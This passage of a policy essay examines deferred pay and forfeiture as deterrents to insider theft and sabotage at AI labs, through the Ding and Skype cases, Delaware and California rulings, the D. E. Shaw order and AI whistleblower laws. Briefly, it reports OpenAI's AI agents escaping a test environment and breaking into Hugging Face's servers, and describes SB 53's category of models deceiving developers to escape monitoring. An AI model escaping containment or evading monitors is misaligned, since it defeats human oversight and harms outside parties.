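The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. A second indictment in February 2025 raised this to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. The defence argued that he had never used, sold or passed on the documents, and that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors had access to many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for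 Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury took about three hours to convict him on all 14 counts.

In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions but upheld those for theft (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He wrote that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding hoped to make money from the theft (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

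On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. The State Department later imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

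### How Google missed the uploads

Google, which has some of the best security engineers in the world, took about nineteen months to learn what Ding was doing. He copied text from internal pages into a notes program, which stripped out the labels that Google's monitoring software looked for. That software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. While Ding was in China, an intern swiped his badge to make it look as if he were in the office.

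In early December 2023, Google found that Ding had uploaded 66 files. When an investigator called him in China, he denied that he was looking for another job. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. Google discovered the rest only at the end of the month, when someone outside the company reported his public presentation in Beijing. By then he had given notice and booked a one-way flight for 7 January. FBI agents searched his house on 6 January.

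If Ding had flown out a few weeks earlier, prosecutors might never have been able to bring him to court. Google could still have cancelled his unvested shares. Forfeiture has this advantage over criminal law because a company doesn't need to catch someone to stop paying them. But Ding had already resigned, so he would have lost those shares anyway.

### Theft by people who are already leaving

That difficulty applies to most engineers who take files to a new employer. Suppose an engineer with $5 million of unvested shares accepts a job at a rival. She forfeits the shares by resigning, whether or not she copies any files. The shares gave her a reason to stay, and the rival may have had to pay her a lot to leave, but once she has decided to go, the shares give her no reason not to copy files.

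On an ordinary four-year vesting schedule, someone who left after seventeen months, as Li did, would forfeit almost two-thirds of the original grant. That forfeiture would not penalize theft, because an employee who stole nothing would lose the same shares by leaving. In an employee's last week, the hostage that matters is what the employee expects to keep after leaving: vested shares the company can cancel, bonuses it has yet to pay, and cash it can sue for.

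Levandowski's bonus was a hostage of this kind, since he received $92 million after he left. His case is the most troubling for anyone who hopes to rely on deferred pay, because he took the files while Google still held this very large sum. The bonus may have failed more because of poor detection than because of any flaw in the bonus itself.

An insider who steals but intends to stay can still lose unvested pay if caught. Ding kept his job for more than a year and a half after the first uploads, and he could have lost his salary and any unvested shares if discovered at any point. A spy who needs continued access faces the same risk. For such people, unvested pay works as a hostage only to the extent that the company is likely to catch them.

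### Why known thefts cannot give a rate

An engineer who thought about stealing and decided that the shares were worth more leaves no record, so these cases can't show that large rewards fail to prevent theft.

The public record of thefts doesn't show how many thefts deferred pay prevented. Suppose two industries have 1,000 engineers each. In the first, 50 are tempted to steal, and fear of forfeiture stops 40 of them. In the second, only ten are tempted, and forfeiture stops none of them. Ten engineers steal in each industry, and if companies catch three in each, the public records are identical, even though deferred pay prevented 80% of the potential thefts in the first industry and none in the second.

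The record also omits undiscovered thefts, and some kinds of case are more likely to enter it than others. Companies are more likely to sue when an engineer has joined a rival they already regard as an enemy, as when Google sued Uber and xAI sued OpenAI. Prosecutors choose cases according to their own priorities, and the Justice Department publicised Ding's case heavily. Reporters prefer stories about rich thieves. Companies, prosecutors and reporters all have little reason to document contented engineers who took nothing.

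It would help to know how often departing technical staff take files, but the count depends heavily on which files are included. Ding's lawyers presented his notes as a personal record of his work, and many engineers probably leave with a few such documents on a home computer. Google seems to have regarded such copying as fairly routine, since it closed the case of the 66 files after a call and a signed promise to delete them. A survey that counted every saved presentation would find many takers but reveal little about the theft of model weights.

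A lab's own records could show whether employees with more unvested equity copy fewer files, which a list of famous thieves cannot show. The lab could compare employees in similar jobs, some with large unvested grants and others whose grants had just vested, and see whether unusual downloads rose after the vesting date. It would need to allow for resignations, which also tend to follow vesting, and the comparison would still miss thieves who copied files as carefully as Ding did.

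### Theft for gain compared with sabotage

The people in these cases all wanted, or allegedly wanted, to use an employer's technology in their next job, so the cases are weaker evidence about insiders who might damage an AI system or try to take control of it.

A saboteur may have nothing to sell and, if acting from anger, may not care that the damage brings no profit. One software worker received four years in prison, longer than either Levandowski or Ding, for planting "kill switch" code on his employer's network, which caused hundreds of thousands of dollars in losses, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*. An employee who expects to be fired also expects to lose their unvested shares, so the shares deter sabotage least when the employee is likely to be angriest.

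An insider who stays to alter a model needs access to it, and people with access usually still have unvested pay. Unlike a departing engineer, they can't wait until they have collected it all. A patient saboteur in a well-paid job might therefore have more to lose than Li did when he resigned.

Someone who hoped to use a powerful AI system to seize power would have much less reason to worry about losing equity. If the attempt failed, they would probably face years in prison, and losing their shares would add little to that punishment. If it succeeded, the company might be unable to withhold anything from them.

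## When courts let employers keep deferred pay: Skype, Cantor Fitzgerald and LKQ

A lab can use deferred pay against thieves only if courts let it keep the money when an employee objects. Most American rulings on this concern employees who joined a rival but stole nothing. Delaware, where many companies incorporate, lets employers make pay conditional on not competing, but California, where many AI engineers work, generally does not.

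### Skype's right to buy back vested shares

In June 2011, Yee Lee, a former product manager at the internet-calling company Skype, disclosed that his vested options were worthless, shortly before Microsoft was due to complete its $8.5 billion purchase of the company. He had joined in March 2010, when investors led by the private equity firm Silver Lake owned Skype. Skype's *Stock Option Grant Agreement* (2010) gave him options on 750 shares at $255.52 each. He resigned about a year later to join a start-up, expecting to keep the 20% of his options that had vested.

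One sentence in the agreement required anyone who left, and whose shares "are to be repurchased", to exercise any vested options and then accept the terms of a separate partnership agreement. The investors could buy the shares back at the grant price, according to Om.co's *Skype's latest stock option mess*. Lee would therefore have had to pay $255.52 for each share and sell it for the same amount. If his 150 vested shares had been worth $700 each, or $105,000 in total, he would still have received only the $38,328 he paid for them. Lee (2011) recounted in *How employees get screwed in private equity deals* that a Skype lawyer told him the options had "no financial value".

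The buy-back applied to people who resigned or were fired for cause. Primack (2011) reports in *Skype* that it covered American staff who joined after the investors took over, while many employees from the eBay years had ordinary options. Two corporate lawyers told him that such terms were fairly common at companies owned by private equity firms, though usually only for top executives.

A Skype spokesman told Reuters that the clause helped to retain the best people and that "you've got to be in it to win it" (quoted in TWAndrews, 2011, *Skype options turn out to be worthless*, an online discussion). Fortune's *Defending Skype and private equity* (2011) argued that a former employee who joins a competitor should not keep profiting from the business they are now trying to beat. It also argued that the company has to give options to a replacement, which dilutes everyone else's stake unless it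 first buys back the former employee's.

The argument about competitors does not fit Lee's contract, because Skype had waived his non-compete and he would have lost the same gain by retiring. The clause only penalized leaving early, and it may not have been good even at retaining people. AVC's *You Got To Be In It To Win It*, a venture capitalist's blog post, recalls that employees who understood such terms tended to leave sooner, because they doubted their equity would ever pay out.

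Lee complained in public but did not sue, so no court ruled on the clause. Primack (2011), in *Skype's stock situation*, thought Lee was careless not to consult a lawyer before he quit, but also called the contract incomprehensible, perhaps deliberately so. OpenAI's recruits later overlooked a similarly brief line about a "general release".

### Cantor Fitzgerald and the price of joining a rival

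The leading Delaware case involved much richer people and a clearer clause. Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial services firm organized as a limited partnership, pays departing partners a first sum within 90 days and the rest in four annual instalments. The partnership agreement let the firm withhold any instalment if the former partner had competed with it before that instalment was due. Competing included working for a rival and soliciting Cantor's customers or staff.

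Six partners who worked for Cantor's Hong Kong affiliate resigned in 2010 and 2011, and all joined competitors within a year. Cantor withheld between just under $100,000 and more than $5 million from each. They sued, and in January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, ruled for them in *Ainslie, Brad, et al. v. Cantor Fitzgerald LP*. The court treated the clause Cantor relied on as a restraint of trade and found it unreasonable, largely because it lasted four years. Cantor owed the six nearly $9 million under that ruling, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

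A year later, in *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision. It distinguished a promise not to compete from a condition on payment. If someone breaks such a promise by joining a rival, the old employer can sue for damages or ask a judge to order the person to stop working there. Because such an order can deprive people of their livelihood, courts enforce the promise only if it is reasonable in length, geography and purpose. Cantor's clause was a condition on its duty to pay. A partner was free to join a rival, but Cantor then owed them nothing more.

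The distinction also avoids the rule against penalties, which Dickens and colleagues gave as one reason employers seldom demand large bonds. That rule applies to sums a person must pay for breaking a contract. A partner who fails to meet a condition has not broken the contract, so a court has no breach to measure the sum against.

Cantor had sued two of the six in Hong Kong to enforce a separate non-compete in their employment contracts. The court held the non-compete unenforceable and refused to stop them from working for the rival, but under Delaware law Cantor could still keep their deferred pay because they had gone to work there.

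The approach is known as the employee choice doctrine, because it assumes that someone who resigns has weighed the forfeited money against the new job. But a partner who would forfeit $5 million is unlikely to leave for a job that pays $1 million more, so the clause works much like a ban. The court listed about twenty states that treat such forfeitures as restraints of trade for this reason. The justices answered that the partner may still leave, that the public doesn't lose the partner's services, and that Delaware's partnership statute calls for giving "maximum effect" to freedom of contract. They left room for exceptions in cases of bad faith or extreme unfairness.

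Cantor's agreement also made former partners forfeit their instalments if they disparaged the firm in the media. The managing partner could decide whether they had, in its "sole and absolute discretion" but in good faith. The Supreme Court ruled only on the condition about competing, so it did not decide whether a firm may withhold money from a critic. But a lawyer could easily recast OpenAI's old ban on criticism as a condition of payment and cite the court's reasoning to defend it.

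### LKQ and money already received

LKQ, which sells recycled car parts, paid Robert Rutledge a salary of about $109,000 to run a plant in Florida. It also gave him restricted stock units, which it reserved for roughly 2% of its workforce. Under the unit agreements, anyone who joined a competitor within nine months of leaving forfeited the units and any shares received from them, and had to repay the proceeds of any shares already sold. Rutledge resigned in April 2021 and started work for a competitor five days later. LKQ demanded eight years of stock proceeds, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

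Rutledge had also signed an ordinary non-compete of the same length. A federal trial court in Illinois held that the non-compete and the stock agreements were both unreasonable restraints of trade. On appeal, the Seventh Circuit agreed about the non-compete, which Illinois law governed, but was unsure about the stock agreements, which Delaware law governed. In *LKQ Corporation v. Rutledge* (2024), it asked Delaware's Supreme Court whether the Cantor ruling extended to less sophisticated employees and to forfeitures this sweeping.

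In *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, Chief Justice Seitz (2024) wrote that the Cantor ruling also covered stock units, because it had rested on Delaware's general respect for contracts as well as on its partnership statute. He added that companies would be less willing to offer such benefits if courts did not enforce the terms.

Rutledge had already received the money, but that didn't matter either. Seitz relied on two earlier cases about W.R. Berkley, an insurance company. One former executive had to return more than $200,000 in stock benefits after joining a competitor, and another had to give back about $180,000 in option profits. The judges described the repayments as the return of an extra benefit whose terms the employee had broken. The doctrine is least convincing here. A company that withholds an instalment can say that its duty to pay never arose, but LKQ had paid Rutledge years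 earlier, and he may have spent the money. From his side, a bill for eight years of past pay looks much more like a penalty.

Seitz left open an exception for a clawback so long and so harsh that it leaves an unsophisticated employee no real choice. When the case returned to the Seventh Circuit as *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, the court read this exception narrowly and held in January 2025 that Rutledge did not qualify. He was a manager and had accepted an award that few employees received. The court sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether he had broken the agreements.

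An AI researcher with $10 million in shares would find it even harder to claim to be unsophisticated. LKQ therefore matters more than Cantor for labs. Under Delaware law, a clawback can still apply to the cash an employee receives for shares in a tender offer.

### Later Delaware rulings

In February 2026, Delaware's Supreme Court decided two cases a week apart, with differing implications. In *North American Fire v. Doorly*, a company dismissed an employee for cause, and he automatically forfeited his units, including vested ones, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds Restrictive Covenants Still Enforceable* (2026). The company then sued him for breaking the promises he had made in return for those units. He argued that the promises no longer bound him because the company had taken back everything it gave for them. The lower court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed,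 holding that the test is whether each side gave something when they made the contract, as Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Automatic Forfeiture Provision Does Not Invalidate Contract*. An employer may therefore take back the units that served as a hostage and still enforce the promises they secured.

The Doorly ruling did not decide whether the forfeiture itself was fair. That leaves a gap in the doctrine, because the doctrine rests on the choice of an employee who resigns, and an employee whom the company dismisses has made no such choice.

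The other case, *Fortiline, Inc. v. McCall* (Traynor, 2026), limits the doctrine. Fortiline sued 19 people for damages over broken promises not to compete or lure away its customers and staff. It argued that because it was not asking a judge to stop them working, the courts should not review the promises for reasonableness, just as they had not reviewed Cantor's clause. The courts disagreed. An employer suing for damages must prove that the defendant broke a promise and caused a loss, which is quite different from withholding a sum the contract fixed in advance, according to Mondaq's *Delaware courts reject novel attempt to avoid reasonableness review of restrictive covenants*. The employment law firm Littler sees Delaware increasingly treating forfeited equity differently from covenants that employers enforce by injunction. Companies that follow these cases have a good reason to rely on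 forfeited equity.

In a third case, the housing firm Fairstead dismissed its co-founder William Blodgett and cancelled all his equity after he sent internal valuations and business plans from a personal email account to two wealthy families' investment offices, and took 1,100 files. An arbitrator found that he had broken his confidentiality duties, but that his employment contract let the firm cancel only equity tied to pending deals. Fairstead then relied on the separate company agreements that governed his equity to justify cancelling the rest. In May 2026 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that those agreements covered Blodgett's conduct as an owner, not as an employee, so he kept most of his equity, according to HRD's *Court limits employer's right to cancel fired exec's equity for cause*.

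### California's rules

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions, such as the sale of a company. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp.* (1965), the California Supreme Court voided a pension term under which an employer had stopped paying a retired man because he went to work for a competitor. The court read the statute as barring employers from penalising competition as well as from banning it, so the distinction between the two, which decided the Cantor case, makes no difference in California. The state is stricter than most others that reject the employee choice doctrine, because its courts don't uphold a non-compete on the ground that it is reasonable.

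Employers can still make people forfeit pay if they leave early. *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009) concerned a stockbroker who had chosen to take part of his pay in discounted shares that vested after two years. He resigned before then and lost both the shares and the pay that had gone into them. He argued that the forfeited pay was earned wages, which California requires employers to pay departing staff. The state's Supreme Court disagreed, because he had agreed that he would earn the shares only by staying until they vested.

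The two cases are consistent. An engineer who quits halfway through vesting has not earned the rest of the grant, but once she has earned it, her employer cannot take it back just because she works for someone else. State law also forbids employers from reclaiming wages they have already paid, although courts have not settled whether shares and options always count as wages.

### Which state's law applies

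Suppose an engineer in San Francisco leaves a lab for a rival. She has $5 million in unvested shares, $3 million in vested shares and $2 million in cash from a recent tender offer. Her contract says that anyone who joins a competitor within a year forfeits all three. She loses the unvested shares by quitting, whichever state's law applies. The lab could probably also take the vested shares and the cash under Delaware law, but she would almost certainly keep them under California law.

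OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco. Incorporation alone does not bring an employee's contract under Delaware law, so companies usually specify the governing law in the equity agreement. This mattered in Rutledge's case because he worked in Florida, where a forfeiture of vested benefits for competing must pass the ordinary test of reasonableness, according to the law firm Carter Ledyard. LKQ avoided that test because its agreement with him specified Delaware law.

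Californians have more protection. Since 2017, section 925 of the state's Labor Code has let people who mainly live and work there cancel a condition of employment that subjects their disputes to another state's law or courts. This does not apply if the employee's own lawyer negotiated the term. A company could also argue that a stock grant was optional and not a condition of employment. Another California law, in force since 2024, declares non-competes void wherever the employee signed them.

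Delaware judges sometimes defer to California law. In *Ascension Insurance Holdings v. Underwood* (2015), the Court of Chancery refused to enforce a non-compete against a California employee, although the investment agreement containing it chose Delaware law. But that decision came before *Cantor* and *LKQ*, and a Delaware judge might see less conflict with California's policy in a clause that only takes away deferred pay than in a ban on competing. The outcome could depend on whether the lab or the engineer sues first, and an engineer with $5 million at stake may prefer to settle or stay at the lab.

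### Freedom of contract and pay already earned

The case for enforcement is strongest for people like Cantor's partners, who earned a great deal, could afford lawyers and knew the terms. They also benefited from the clause while they were at the firm, because money withheld from former partners stayed in the business. AI researchers whom several labs are competing to hire are similarly able to refuse bad terms or demand more pay for accepting them.

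Forfeiture can also protect secrets that are otherwise hard to protect. A researcher who remembers which training methods failed can use that knowledge at a rival without copying a file. The old employer may never be able to prove this, but it can easily find out where the researcher works. In the deterrence condition, p is close to one for joining a competitor and much lower for misusing a secret, so a clause that penalises the move is far easier to enforce. The clause also penalises everyone who joins a competitor without misusing secrets, which is why California does not allow it.

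One argument against enforcement is that the money is usually pay for work the employee has already done, so a company that takes it back gets the work at a discount. According to the plaintiffs' brief, Cantor's internal documents suggested that it relied on the clause to avoid paying an estimated 40% of former partners. A company that withholds deferred pay this often regularly saves money by doing so, which gives it a reason to define competition broadly. Employees also rarely have equal bargaining power. Lee had worked in technology for more than 15 years and still missed the sentence that cost him his options, and Rutledge was a plant manager who presumably signed what his employer gave him.

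California's technology industry has grown enormously without enforceable non-competes, and most AI labs have chosen to locate there. This weakens the claim that labs need to penalise people for joining a rival, though it does not prove that they can do without forfeiture altogether. Penalising people for joining a rival also needs much more justification than penalising them for theft.

### Making theft and sabotage forfeitable

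Section 16600 protects lawful work, so it should not prevent a lab from penalising an engineer who steals model weights or secretly alters a model. The remaining obstacles are the rules on earned wages and penalties, which differ for each kind of pay.

Unvested equity is the safest kind of deferred pay to make forfeitable. A lab can dismiss an employee who steals and stop the vesting, and *Schachter* suggests that the employee can't claim the unvested equity as wages.

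A payment due after departure would also restrain people who are about to resign and have already accepted losing their unvested shares. A lab could promise to pay an engineer $2 million two years after she leaves, unless a court or arbitrator has found that she stole or sabotaged its technology. Delaware courts would probably treat this as a valid condition. A California court might too, if the contract made clear from the start that the money was on top of her ordinary pay and that she would earn it only by meeting the condition. Federal pension law could interfere, because it restricts when employees can forfeit income that a plan defers until after employment, but it largely exempts plans limited to senior or highly paid staff.

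Vested shares are riskier to take back. A contract could let the lab buy them back at cost after a finding of theft, and Delaware courts would probably enforce it. In California, the employee could argue that the shares are wages or that the clause is a penalty. The state's Civil Code lets judges relieve people of harsh forfeitures, but not when the breach was wilful or fraudulent, so a deliberate thief would have a weak case. Salary already paid is a poor candidate for forfeiture, and the lab would do better to sue for its losses.

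The wording needs care, as Fairstead found. Each document that governs the equity should name the same acts and cover what people do as employees. A confidentiality clause would not apply to someone who sabotages a model without revealing anything, so the contract has to define sabotage separately, for example as knowingly disabling a safeguard without permission. That definition should exclude honest mistakes and authorised security tests, as well as reports to authorities, which other laws protect.

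Someone must also decide whether misconduct has been proven. Cantor's managing partner could judge former partners itself. A lab that wants its staff to accept a large forfeiture would do better to leave that decision to an independent arbitrator, who can decide on the balance of probabilities without waiting for a criminal conviction. Arbitration can still be slow, as Google found with Levandowski, so the contract should let the lab hold disputed money in a separate account until the arbitrator rules, and require it to pay interest if the employee wins.

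## Laws against paying for silence: the D. E. Shaw order and California's SB 53

A lab that makes employees forfeit pay for theft can't do the same for every unwelcome disclosure, because some American laws forbid companies to use pay to keep people from talking to the government. The SEC, the American financial regulator, has enforced one such rule against D. E. Shaw, an investment firm that withheld deferred pay. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies specifically to AI developers. Neither protects an employee who takes a safety concern to a journalist or an outside researcher.

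### The release that D. E. Shaw's staff had to sign

Rule 21F-17 took effect in August 2011, after Congress told the SEC to encourage whistleblowers. Under the rule, no one may impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report breaks the rule.

D. E. Shaw is a New York firm that mainly runs hedge funds and managed about $109 billion in 2023. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023), between 2011 and 2023 it required about 400 departing employees to sign a general release to receive deferred compensation and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars. In the release, they affirmed that they had not filed a complaint against the firm with any government agency, regulator or court.

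Only employees who had not filed a complaint could sign the statement honestly and collect their deferred pay. Suppose an analyst reported the firm to the SEC in March and resigned in June with $2 million of deferred pay still to come. She could refuse to sign, but she would lose the money and might reveal that she had complained. Or she could sign a false statement and worry that the firm would find out.

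Some people who resigned also signed clawback agreements. If they did not sign the release, or later revoked it, they had to return any deferred pay they had received and cover the firm's legal costs of recovering it. The release requirement applied to managing directors, people with non-competes and people the firm had dismissed. The SEC noted that the first two groups generally had more access to confidential information.

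In September 2023, D. E. Shaw agreed to pay a $10 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC did not need to find that the firm had withheld anyone's pay for reporting. It knew of one former employee whom the confidentiality terms and the release had at first discouraged from talking to SEC staff. OpenAI's main defence of its departure agreements, that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, would therefore be a poor answer to a charge under this rule.

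In 2017, D. E. Shaw emailed all staff to say that no agreement prevented them from going to regulators, and it put similar wording in policies they had to acknowledge. But it kept using the old release for another six years, and the SEC found a violation despite these assurances.

The penalty came to about $25,000 per release, which is small compared with deferred pay worth millions. NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step* argues that the SEC should count every silencing contract as a separate violation and fine the company either $510,962 or $1,116,140 for each. For 400 releases, the total would be about $204 million or $446 million.

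### What the rule covers at an AI lab

OpenAI's old departure agreement closely resembled D. E. Shaw's release. Both companies withheld valuable pay until a departing employee signed, and most employees' original contracts gave little or no warning of the terms. OpenAI's terms were broader because they banned criticism of the company to anyone, for life. If those terms made no exception for reports to the SEC, as the 2024 complaint to the commission alleged, the D. E. Shaw order is a close precedent.

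The rule also applies to private companies. The law firm Seward & Kissel notes that the SEC has enforced it against one, Monolith Resources. OpenAI therefore can't avoid the rule by staying private.

But many warnings about AI do not involve securities law. If a lab told investors that a model had passed a safety test it had failed, an employee could report possible fraud, whether the investors had bought listed shares or joined a private funding round. A lab that honestly tells investors its models may be dangerous and then builds them has not deceived anyone. Coxon did not allege deception either; he objected to the race itself. The rule also covers only communication with the SEC, so a company can still forbid an employee to give the same information to a newspaper.

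In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the SEC's whistleblower programme, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Most employees raise a concern with a manager first, and if the company fires them before they report to the SEC, they have to rely on some other law.

### Who can report what under SB 53

SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its main whistleblower provisions protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a model causing death or injury after its developer loses control of it, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that increases the risk of catastrophe.

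*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that every employee is protected when reporting a violation of SB 53 itself, but only "covered employees" are protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. LawAI considers it unclear who counts as covered. A researcher who tests whether models can help with biological weapons almost certainly does, but an engineer who maintains the computers and happens to notice a model evading its monitors may not. Early drafts of the bill also covered contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, which reports that the bill's sponsor could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

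If the lab has not broken SB 53, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines that risk as one where a model is foreseeably likely to contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

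An employee does not need proof, but these thresholds exclude some serious harm. If a tester expects a model to launch a cyberattack that would injure 30 people and cost hospitals $200 million, her warning does not meet the definition. She might still have protection if the lab had broken SB 53, for example by ignoring its own published safety framework.

The law also limits whom she can tell. FindLaw lists California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, private safety organisations or the public.

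LawAI says these protections apply only to employees whose employment contracts come under California law, so most of Google DeepMind's London staff have to rely on UK law.

### Contract terms and remedies under SB 53

SB 53 forbids a developer from making or enforcing any rule, policy or contract that "prevents" a covered employee from making one of these disclosures. It also forbids retaliation for making one. A lab therefore can't use a lifetime ban on criticism to block a qualifying report to the attorney general, but SB 53 doesn't stop it from enforcing the ban against someone who gives an interview.

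The word "prevents" may leave room for a forfeiture clause, because a lab could argue that an employee who would lose equity for making a report is still free to make it. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning about competition in the Cantor case. The SEC's word, "impede", more easily covers a financial condition. I expect a lab to lose this argument in California, where courts have long treated a penalty for competing much like a ban. Cancelling equity because of a protected report would probably also count as retaliation. The law refers to employees, so it is less clear whether a former employee shut out of a share sale could use these provisions.

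Under SB 53, a covered employee can sue over retaliation and ask a judge for a quick order to stop it. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps her considerably because companies rarely write down that they are firing someone for reporting a danger. The law also lets an employee who wins recover legal fees, but it sets no formula for compensating lost equity and offers no reward like the SEC's.

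Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company and keep anyone who reports informed about the investigation. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, which addresses one of the problems at OpenAI, where people signed terms without advice.

Anonymity may protect an employee's equity better than the right to sue. Suppose a researcher with $4 million of unvested shares thinks there is a 40% chance that her lab will dismiss her if she reports a danger under her own name. Her expected loss is $1.6 million. An even chance of recovering the full amount in court would reduce that to $800,000, though the lawsuit might take years. If reporting anonymously lowered the chance of dismissal to 5%, her expected loss would be $200,000 without any lawsuit. But if only a handful of people know a test result, the lab may be able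 to guess who reported it.

SB 53 does less to expose theft by insiders. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the final version dropped a requirement for companies to report code theft that causes no physical harm. A lab can therefore sometimes keep a theft quiet. An employee who thought this was wrong would have to show that the stolen model created a catastrophic risk, or that the lab had broken some other duty.

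In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch find the protections inadequate as written but think the state could improve them through how it interprets the law. A broad reading of "covered employee" would help an engineer who notices a danger outside her own job, though it could not add journalists or private evaluators to the list of recipients for protected disclosures.

### The federal bill

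The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. An employee would not have to show that the company had broken a law or that more than 50 people might die. The tester with evidence of a $200 million attack on hospitals would have a much better claim under the federal bill than under SB 53.

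*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) applies the bill to a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and told a government body. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers dangers of this kind but protects only government employees, while protections for private-sector workers generally cover only particular types of wrongdoing.

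The bill would also protect employees who report security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology. This helps companies worried about rogue insiders, because colleagues may notice poor security before managers do. Aschenbrenner's memo at OpenAI was about such weaknesses. Employees who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. Employers could not use contracts to make staff waive these rights or take disputes to private arbitration.

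Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical terms, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the terms their best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as must-pass. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contained whistleblower protections. AI bills in general were moving slowly. House committees approved eleven over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

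Even under a good statute, it can be hard to prove why someone lost their job. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. Other employees who can't tell which account is true may still decide that objecting is risky.

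### Labour board policy on severance terms

The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American law on workers' right to organise, restricts silence clauses for a different reason. Broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms can require workers to give up their right to discuss working conditions and help one another. In its 2023 *McLaren Macomb* decision, the board held that a company breaks the law by offering a severance agreement with such terms, even if the employee never signs it and the company never enforces it.

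The rule has survived under President Trump, though with less support from the agency. In February 2025, the board's acting general counsel, who directs its prosecutions, withdrew guidance on enforcing *McLaren Macomb*, citing a backlog of cases, according to Perkins Coie (2026). But in March 2026, an administrative law judge applied the decision against the employer Valley Radiology, according to CDF Labor Law's *Non-Disparagement Severance Clause Restrictions Persist In The Second Trump Administration, For Now* (2026). The board itself followed the decision again on 7 April. It declined to reconsider the precedent because it lacked the three-member majority it traditionally requires to overturn one, according to Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now*.

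The Senate removed that obstacle in August by confirming a third Republican member. The NLRB's new general counsel has asked the board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in the Valley Radiology case, according to Foley's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb*. Her preferred test would still prohibit some silence clauses. She argues in her brief that it would make Valley Radiology's non-disparagement term unlawful, but not its confidentiality term. The new majority overturned its first precedent on 23 September, but that decision concerned discipline for workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. The decision left *McLaren Macomb* in place, though that precedent looked vulnerable that autumn.

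Federal labour law would give AI researchers only partial protection. It generally excludes supervisors, and a senior researcher who directs a team may count as one. It protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, so it might cover a group that objects to losing equity for criticising the company. A lone researcher who warns that a model could help someone make a weapon would have a much weaker claim.

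### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The dismissals that Nolan discussed show how these laws can leave an employee unprotected. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently.

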